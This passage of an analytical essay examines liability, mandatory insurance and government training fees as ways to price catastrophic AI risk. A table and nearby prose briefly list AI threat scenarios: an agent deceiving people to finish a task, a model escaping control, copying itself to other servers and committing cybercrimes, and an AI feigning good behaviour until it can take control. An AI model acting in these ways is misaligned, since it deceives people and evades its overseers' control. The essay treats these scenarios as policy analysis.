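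Weil concedes that when American legislatures change the rules for lawsuits, they almost always make suing harder. But legislators considering a ban on powerful AI might find his plan moderate by comparison. California's 2025 law on advanced AI instead requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. It limits fines to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

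Under wrongful-death law in almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what life was worth to the person who died. If everyone died at once and without pain, damages under these rules would be zero, as would the premium for extinction insurance. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his plan would apply the rules so literally, but he would like states to change them.

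### Estimates by juries

Trout expects courts' estimates to vary widely and to miss much of the relevant information. He also thinks developers would learn little from extra damages about which risks to reduce, so they might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety work. He would prefer that developers pay a fee before training a model.

Weil has replied to similar criticisms from others that a regulator deciding how strict to be would also have to estimate the risk, and before anyone had seen the system fail. A jury would know how it failed and could hear experts from both sides.

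The experts could use tests of the model. Suppose they find a 10 percent chance that it is capable of causing a particular disaster, and a 1 percent chance that it would do so if it were capable. The chance of disaster by that route is then 0.1 percent. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they test would give a minimum for N, since they can't test every route. Weil wants juries to decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident, though jurors may find it hard to ignore what they have learned since.

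He argues that inconsistent awards would do little damage if juries didn't tend to award too much or too little, because developers respond to the average. This is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer that can pay no more than $10 billion would expect to pay $5.5 billion, just over half the correct amount.

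Large awards could also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. If a test might give a jury evidence that adds $10 billion to the damages, a developer has a reason not to run it. After an accident, the developer would also have a reason to settle quickly with the victims and keep the details secret. The plan would work better if the law required developers to test their models and report accidents.

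### Whether anyone could pay the $10 billion

The extra damages are useful only if the developer or its insurer can pay them. If a disaster would cost L and has probability q, and the related accident has probability p, the extra damages are L × q / p. In the example, L is $10 trillion and p is 1,000 times q, so the developer would owe $10 billion in extra damages.

Weil makes the same point in *Your AI Breaks It?* using "warning shots", his term for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, extra damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the most that insurance could pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, half of Trout's estimate. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, the plan would cover disasters of up to about $100 billion.

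Anthropic could pay the $10 billion from the $122 billion of cash and short-term investments that Tully found in its 2026 prospectus. But it would owe $1 trillion for the same $10 trillion risk if there were ten small accidents for every disaster. The risk of extinction is even harder to cover, because everyone's lives together are worth about $107 quadrillion at the American value of a statistical life. A system would have to cause more than five million small accidents for every extinction to keep the extra damages within $20 billion.

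To deal with developers that can't pay damages, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with higher coverage limits for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer couldn't release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to provide the money instead. This would also restrain developers that underestimate the danger, if their insurers were more cautious.

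But covering the full $10.1 billion would be expensive. The insurer would expect to pay out $101 million a year, and the capital would cost another $606 million at the extra return of 6 percent used earlier. Lawmakers would also have to make sure that insurers were allowed to pay punitive damages. An online response to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests making the most ambitious developers insure $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. Trout estimates that insurers would sell $10 billion of coverage but not $100 billion, so the requirement might effectively ban developers without great wealth of their own.

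### Which AI failures would give a warning

Trout also doubts that courts could find enough small accidents related to uninsurable disasters. Whether they could depends on how the system fails. Nobody has data on the largest failures, so the table gives rough judgments based on what the AI system or the people misusing it would be trying to do.

| Failure | Would smaller accidents come first? | Reason |
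|---|---|---|
| A defect in a widely used model | Usually | The same defect causes errors in everyday use |
| An agent deceives people to finish a narrow task | Usually | It may not care whether they find out afterwards |
| Criminals use a model for cyberattacks | Often | Small companies are easier targets than a power grid |
| An AI system tries to escape control too early | Sometimes | It may harm people before its developer stops it |
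| Terrorists use a model to design a virus | Rarely | A failed attempt may injure nobody, and the first success could start a pandemic |
| An AI system behaves well until it can take control | Almost never | A small accident would reveal its intentions |

Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone catches it. Its victims could sue, and a court could reasonably conclude that a more capable model might have done far worse. But if a model helps terrorists who plan to release a virus, and the police arrest them first, nobody has an injury to sue over, even though the model may have brought them close to success.

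Weil replies that his plan doesn't need many accidents, or even any, as long as developers expect them. A developer might be confident that its system would never attempt a small fraud, but unsure about slightly different versions of the system. It would still have a reason to prevent both the fraud and anything worse. Weil accepts that the plan fails if developers can be confident that no smaller accident will come first. In that case, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

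Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without making the disaster less likely. Weil acknowledges this in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, and says courts should therefore look closely at how each accident is related to the disaster. The formula raises the damages for each accident as accidents become rarer, but this protects against the problem only while the developer can pay them. Suppose a developer with $50 billion prevents 99 percent of its accidents and leaves the $10 trillion disaster just as likely. The extra damages for an accident would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion, but the developer could pay at most $50 billion, and the chance of an accident would fall to 1 in 10,000. Its expected payment would therefore fall from $100 million to $5 million.

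Some contributions to a disaster would never lead to a lawsuit. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes a developer that publishes details of its model and helps its rivals catch up. The leading developers might then take less care, but no court would hold the developer that published the details responsible for the accident that followed.

### Whether insuring smaller harms prevents larger ones

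Ordinary insurance might reduce catastrophic risk even without extra damages. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue that it could help where small and large disasters have the same causes. An insurer that would have to pay for an escaped agent's cybercrimes, for example, might require the developer to monitor its agents more closely. That monitoring could also catch an agent attempting something much worse.

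Insurers have reduced some risks this way. Trout describes how American employers became liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, which led their insurers to send inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better technology probably explains some of the drop. Factory accidents were also common enough for insurers to learn which machines were dangerous, while they would have far less experience of AI agents escaping control.

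Even with shared causes, the incentive would be weak. If better monitoring halved the chances of both the $100 million accident and the $10 trillion disaster, it would be worth $50.5 million to society. But an insurer that covered only the accident would save $500,000, so its discount couldn't exceed that. A developer that cared only about its premium wouldn't spend $1 million on the monitoring, even though society would gain about 50 times that amount.

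Insurance for everyday accidents would probably improve safety least. Trout finds that insurers can do little to improve safety where accidents are small or mainly hurt customers, because the market already punishes careless companies. He would therefore require insurance for catastrophic risks but not for routine ones. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law also holds them liable.

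### What cyber insurance achieved

An insurer can reward a precaution only if it can tell whether the customer has taken it. The best evidence on this comes from cyber insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the growth of cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that made companies disclose thefts of personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the legal costs. By 2012, the Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would use their claims records to learn which defences worked, then charge less to customers that adopted them.

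This mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could miss important details. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on customers' revenue and industry, so better security saved them little. Insurers also failed to predict a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, after which they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

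Insurers' claims records were less useful than officials had hoped, partly because the lawyers managing investigations sometimes didn't want the records to show which defences had been in place. In 2022, the federal government passed its own law requiring reports of cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the federal government should have collected this information 20 years earlier, and that governments should now require AI companies to report accidents and test their systems.

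Other observers think cyber insurers did better. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout says they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on several defences to require. This view is compatible with the less favourable one if insurers improved only after many years, and mainly where they could check a defence from outside. Neither account compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so it is hard to know how much insurance changed security overall.

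AI insurers could probably start by asking for basic precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. They use the study to argue that AI risks are hard to assess, but an insurer can easily ask for access controls. It would be much harder to check whether a model was only pretending to behave well. An insurer might reward a developer for preventing data theft while ignoring the danger that worries researchers most.

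### Whether insurance would speed up deployment

Insurance could make each use of AI safer and still increase the total risk. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, being unable to insure an activity amounts to a ban on it, so the new AI exclusions may slow adoption. If so, restoring coverage would speed it up. Suppose insurers' safety requirements halved the chance of an accident for each company that used AI agents, but three times as many companies used them. The expected number of accidents would rise by 50 percent.

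Trout's point that even crude premiums rise with deployment is only a partial answer, because they don't reflect catastrophes that the policy excludes.

More deployment would increase some dangers more than others. If another thousand companies used AI for bookkeeping, a defect in a shared model could do more damage, but terrorists would find it no easier to design a virus. But the developer could spend the extra revenue on training more capable models, which might make both dangers worse.

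## A government fee on training risky AI models

Insurance premiums and extra damages work only if somebody can pay after an accident. A government could instead charge developers before they train a dangerous model, while they still have money. Trout proposed such a fee in 2024, as part of a government programme that would also promise to compensate victims. The fee could make developers pay even for the risk of extinction, which insurance can't do. But officials would have to estimate the size of the risk, and experts disagree so much that one reasonable-looking fee could be a thousand times as large as another.

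### Charging for harm that may never happen

A Pigouvian charge, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, is a fee equal to the expected harm an activity does to others. If burning a tonne of coal does $40 of damage to a factory's neighbours, a fee of $40 a tonne makes the owner count that damage as a cost. The owner will then switch to a cleaner fuel if it costs less than $40 extra.

The same kind of fee can be charged for the risk of a disaster that may never happen. In the earlier example, liability gave a developer with $50 billion of assets too little reason to spend $1 billion a year on halving a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion accident. A Pigouvian fee equal to the expected damage would be $5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it, so the precaution would leave the developer $1.5 billion a year better off. The developer would need enough money to pay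 the fee, but not the $500 billion an accident would cost.

The fee also avoids the cost of capital that makes private insurance expensive. To cover a $1 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, investors would want about $60 billion a year on top of the expected loss of $1 billion. A government could charge just the $1 billion, and a developer that halved the risk would halve its bill. However, taxpayers would then bear the risk without the compensation investors would have demanded.

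In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that when harm is hard to reverse, governments should charge for the activity that causes it rather than for what customers buy later. This supports a fee on training, because thieves can copy a dangerous model once it exists, and a tax on its paying users would come too late.

Even a perfectly accurate fee wouldn't remove the advantage of being first. As in the earlier example of a delayed model, the developer might still skip the precaution if taking it meant losing profits to a rival.

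### Trout's programme step by step

The programme would be compulsory for developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. New York's law on advanced AI already uses a threshold of this kind. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For each training run above the threshold, Trout's programme would work as follows:

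1. Officials list the disasters the model might cause and put a dollar value on each.
2. Experts estimate how likely each disaster is. Developers take part in the survey, because they know things about their models that outsiders don't.
3. The government multiplies each disaster's value by its probability and charges the developer the total.
4. If a disaster happens, the government compensates the victims.
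5. The fees help pay for safety research, and developers' own contributions guide which projects receive the most.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run an exercise in which insurers would price hypothetical AI disasters. Officials could get some of the values from that exercise.

A developer could see from an itemised bill which dangers to reduce. If $900 million of a $1 billion fee came from the chance that the model helps someone design a virus, removing dangerous biology papers from the training data might save the developer far more than better protection against bank fraud. With punitive damages, the developer would learn this only after an accident.

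A fee paid before training can't reflect everything the developer does afterwards. The danger also depends on how well the developer protects the model from theft and whether it lets anyone download a copy. A developer that has already paid saves nothing by being careful about either, unless the government charges again before release or refunds part of the fee to developers that pass inspections.

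### How expert disagreement changes the fee

Suppose half the experts think a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a pandemic from an AI-designed virus, and the other half think the chance is one in a million. The pandemic would cause $20 trillion in harm, about what COVID-19 cost the United States. The government could use the ordinary average of the two estimates or the geometric average, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

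| Probability the government uses | Fee | Saving if the developer halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (the optimists) | $20 million | $10 million |
| About 1 in 32,000 (geometric average) | $632 million | $316 million |
| About 1 in 2,000 (ordinary average) | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (the pessimists) | $20 billion | $10 billion |

If the optimists set the fee but the pessimists are right, the developer will refuse to spend even $11 million on a safeguard worth $10 billion to the public. The opposite mistake may lead the developer to abandon a useful model over a danger that justified a fee of only $20 million.

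The ordinary average fits a Pigouvian charge best, because it gives the expected harm if every expert is equally likely to be right. But it gives extreme answers great weight. If 99 experts say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 1,000, so one expert raises the fee from $20 million to $20 billion. The median would stay at 1 in a million, even if that expert were the only one who understood the danger.

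Based on the social cost worked out earlier, the fee for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $107 billion, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue. For a 1 in 1,000 risk, the fee would amount to a ban.

### Rewarding honest estimates

Forecasters usually have a reason to be honest because others can check whether they were right. But waiting a year wouldn't show whether an estimate of a 1-in-1,000 risk was right, and nobody could reward the experts who correctly predicted extinction. Trout therefore suggests the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

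Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 10,000, and also asks them what share of the others will say yes. Sixty say yes and predict that 50 percent of the group will agree. Forty say no and predict 33 percent for yes, and therefore 67 percent for no. The method takes geometric averages, so the group's prediction is 42.5 percent for yes and 56.1 percent for no. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

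Yes: ln(60 / 42.5) = 0.34. No: ln(40 / 56.1) = −0.34.

Everyone who said yes earns a bonus and everyone who said no loses one. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions about the group.

This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that other experts have seen them too. That expert expects "yes" to be more common than the whole group predicts, so "yes" has the higher expected score. An expert who has seen reassuring results expects the opposite. Prelec proved that honesty is the best response when everyone else is honest, provided the group is large and its members start with the same general beliefs.

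There is some evidence that the method works in practice. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about bad research practices. Among those whose charity donations depended on their truth-serum scores, 1.7 percent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. But those psychologists knew what they had done, while experts on AI could be honest and still be wrong about the chance of a disaster.

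Developers would also have far more at stake than a charity donation. Suppose the government averages 20 respondents' estimates of the chance of the $20 trillion pandemic, and one respondent is the developer that will pay the fee. If the developer privately believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 1,000,000, it cuts its fee by about $1 billion. A bonus for honesty would have to be larger than that. Officials could exclude the developer's estimate when calculating its fee, but they would then lose some of the private knowledge the survey was meant to collect.

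Respondents could also collude. If 30 of the 60 experts who meant to say yes secretly agree to say no, "no" gets 70 percent of the answers instead of 40. Its score rises to ln(70 / 56.1) = 0.22, while "yes" scores −0.35. The truth serum would then reward the liars and penalize the experts who honestly said yes. There are only a few large developers, and all of them want lower fees, so collusion is a serious danger unless independent experts greatly outnumber them.

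### Spending the fees on safety research

A Pigouvian charge would discourage risky training regardless of how the government used the revenue. Trout wants to spend it on the safety research that developers tend to neglect. To choose the projects, the programme would use quadratic financing, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018.

Each developer gives what it likes to each project, and the government tops up the total. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

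(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and nobody else gives anything, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing.

The squares and square roots make each developer's incentive to give reflect the benefit to the others. When four developers have given equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them brings the project about four dollars in total. A developer that gains 25 cents from each dollar of research will therefore keep giving, which is worthwhile because the four together gain a full dollar.

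The method rewards wide support, so a developer has a reason to fake it. If the company that gave $4 million split its gift among four subsidiaries, the project would receive $16 million. Developers might also favor research that helps them sell products, such as work to stop chatbots from inventing facts, over research on disasters that mainly threaten outsiders. Letting universities and charities contribute would reduce this problem.

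The government could also spend some of the money on inspectors. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided at most $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Even the lowest fee in the pandemic example is twice that amount.

### Insurance in name only

The programme resembles the original Price-Anderson scheme, in which the government promised to pay for nuclear accidents in return for a fee. The promise would be valuable in a $1 trillion disaster because the government could raise taxes or borrow, though perhaps on bad terms, and victims would know in advance who owed them money.

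For extinction, a government's promise to pay claims would be as worthless as a private policy. The part of the fee that covers extinction is therefore a tax, even if it is called a premium. Because it is a tax, the government can base it on the harm it expects rather than the claims it expects to pay, so the fee can work where insurance fails.

Competition would not correct a tax that was set too low, however. An insurer that charges too little for fire cover loses money and has to raise its price or close. A government that charged too little for the risk of extinction would record a profit every year before the extinction, so its accounts would never reveal the error.

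### What governments have charged for other disasters

American reactor operators used to pay the government $30 a year for each megawatt of heat their reactor could produce. A large reactor of 3,000 megawatts paid $90,000 a year for the government's promise of up to $500 million, enough to fund one full payout every 5,600 years. The fee may well have been high enough, since even the most pessimistic estimate of the chance of a major accident in the 1957 study was 1 in 100,000 a year. But because the fee depended only on power, an operator that installed better backup generators or built far from a city saved nothing. The fee could hardly have made reactors safer, except perhaps by discouraging large ones.

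The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when an American bank fails, is closer to what Trout has in mind. It charged all banks the same rate for almost sixty years, but since 1993 it has charged riskier banks more, based on their capital and on inspectors' ratings. At first the safest banks paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents, so a bank with $1 billion of deposits could save at most $800,000 a year by becoming safer.

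Even this small incentive mostly vanished. Congress had set a target size for the FDIC's fund, and once the fund reached it, well-rated banks paid nothing into it. Most banks were in this group from 1996 to 2006. During those years, many banks made the loans that failed in the financial crisis, and by the end of 2009 the fund had a deficit of $20.9 billion. An AI fee with the same design would fall to zero after a few years without a disaster, even if the models were becoming more dangerous.

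Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven studied banks in 56 countries in the 1990s and found that deposit insurance encouraged banks to shift risk onto the public, but did so less where premiums depended on risk. This is the best evidence that such premiums improve safety, but it is not conclusive, because governments that charge by risk may also supervise their banks better.

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleaning up oil spills when the polluter can't or won't. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, Congress began financing the fund with a tax of 5 cents a barrel, which later rose to 9 cents. At that rate, the tax on a cargo of a million barrels is $90,000, however safe or unsafe the tanker is. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the law that set up the tax also required double hulls and increased shipowners' liability.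 Those rules are a much better explanation for the decline, because the tax didn't reward the use of safer ships.

Governments have therefore found it easy to collect money for future disasters but hard to base the charge on how safe each payer is. The FDIC partly succeeded, but its inspectors could learn from decades of bank failures.

### Lobbying, training abroad and paying for permission

Under Trout's programme, lobbyists could push for a lower fee by disputing the value placed on a disaster, the choice of experts or the method of averaging. The averaging method alone changes the fee in the pandemic example by a factor of 16. Faivre and Cen point to evidence that companies that lobby more pay lower effective tax rates. They also see a political advantage in taxes, because Congress can pass them with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. But reconciliation is for measures that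 mainly concern money, so it might cover a simple tax on training but not the survey and the promise to victims.

Developers could also avoid the fee by training their models in a country without one. The government could respond by charging any developer that sells a model in the United States, wherever it trained the model. New York's law already applies to developers that make their models available in the state. Companies that need American customers could not avoid such a fee by training abroad, but a foreign developer with no American business could, and its model could still harm Americans.

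Others might stay just below the computing threshold. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only a tenth as many in a little over three years. Its developer could then avoid the fee, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would subject more small companies to the fee.

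A fee might also make people feel entitled to do what they have paid for. In an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that the number of parents who collected their children late roughly doubled at the six centres that introduced a fine. But the fine was only a few dollars, and a developer would probably take a $10 billion charge more seriously. Faivre and Cen accept that companies may treat a tax as the price of carrying on, but note that a ban could be too strong for an activity that also does good.

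This defence is less convincing when the risk is extinction. A factory's neighbours might accept compensation for its coal smoke, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether a developer may risk their lives in return for a fee paid to one government.

### When a limit works better than a fee

A government could limit training directly instead of charging for it. Martin Weitzman, the economist who later studied fat-tailed climate losses, compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the government knew everything, it could get the same result with either. Weitzman asked which approach does less damage when the government is wrong about how much companies value the activity.

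Suppose officials think ten large training runs a year would be best. They can allow only ten, or set a fee that they expect to result in ten. Each additional run is worth $1 billion less to developers than the one before. But every run turns out to be worth $5 billion more to developers than officials thought. Developers still carry out ten runs under the limit, but they carry out fifteen under the fee. The table shows how far each policy falls short of the best outcome for society, including developers.

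| How much more harm each further run does than the last | Best number of runs | Loss from the fee (15 runs) | Loss from the limit (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 14.5 | $0.1 billion | $11.4 billion |
| $9 billion | 10.5 | $101.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

In general, the expected advantage of a fee over a limit is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²,

where c is how quickly the value of further runs falls, b is how quickly their harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error. The fee is better if c is larger than b. If b is larger, as it might be when one more step could lead to a loss of control, the limit is better.

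In this model, uncertainty about how dangerous AI is doesn't by itself favour a fee or a limit, because it leads officials to set both equally badly. But Robert Stavins later showed that a limit becomes more attractive if the activity tends to be most harmful when companies value it most. This seems likely for AI, because the abilities that make a model profitable, such as finding flaws in software, can also make it dangerous.

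The harm may also depend on whether a company is the first to train such a model. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a tax on training data to slow progress towards general AI and pay for safety research. A reader objected that the first company to reach a new level of ability creates most of the new risk and those that follow add less, whereas with carbon emissions a thousand drivers do a thousand times as much harm as one. Trout's fee could allow for this because experts would assess each training run separately, while a flat tax on data or computing power could not.

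Some recent proposals would limit AI development directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would let CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain abilities or the resources that go into them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that includes a monthly ceiling on risk and minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers.

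In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts out smaller. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. A risk ceiling would require the same probability estimates as Trout's fee. Once officials had set a limit on computing power, they could enforce it without those estimates and still charge a fee for the training they allowed.

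### AI levies proposed in 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals to tax AI have aims other than addressing catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from a water fee for data centres to a wealth tax, and none is named as a charge for catastrophic risk. Progressives in Congress want to spread the wealth from AI, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and older people.

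Researchers have mostly taken the same approach. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) addresses shrinking tax revenue and falling living standards. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of calculations each company runs, which is close to a tax on training, but its purpose is to make AI more efficient.

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the harms a tax might address. They suggest a tax on unusually high profits, because the companies that build the largest models create much of the risk and could afford to pay. But they acknowledge that this tax wouldn't put a price on particular harms. A careful developer and a reckless one with the same profits would owe the same amount, just as two reactors of the same size once owed the same amount.

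Trout's more recent work puts more emphasis on private insurance. It recommends that the law require a few major developers to insure catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, and forbid each to rely only on an insurer of its own. The shared insurer could inspect the developers and charge them according to their risk, but it could not cover losses larger than it could pay.

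New York has enacted the closest thing to a government risk levy. From January 2027, developers of the most advanced models with yearly revenue of at least $500 million will have to pay a share of the running costs of the state's new AI oversight office, according to DWT. If the office cost $20 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $4 million, however safe its models were.
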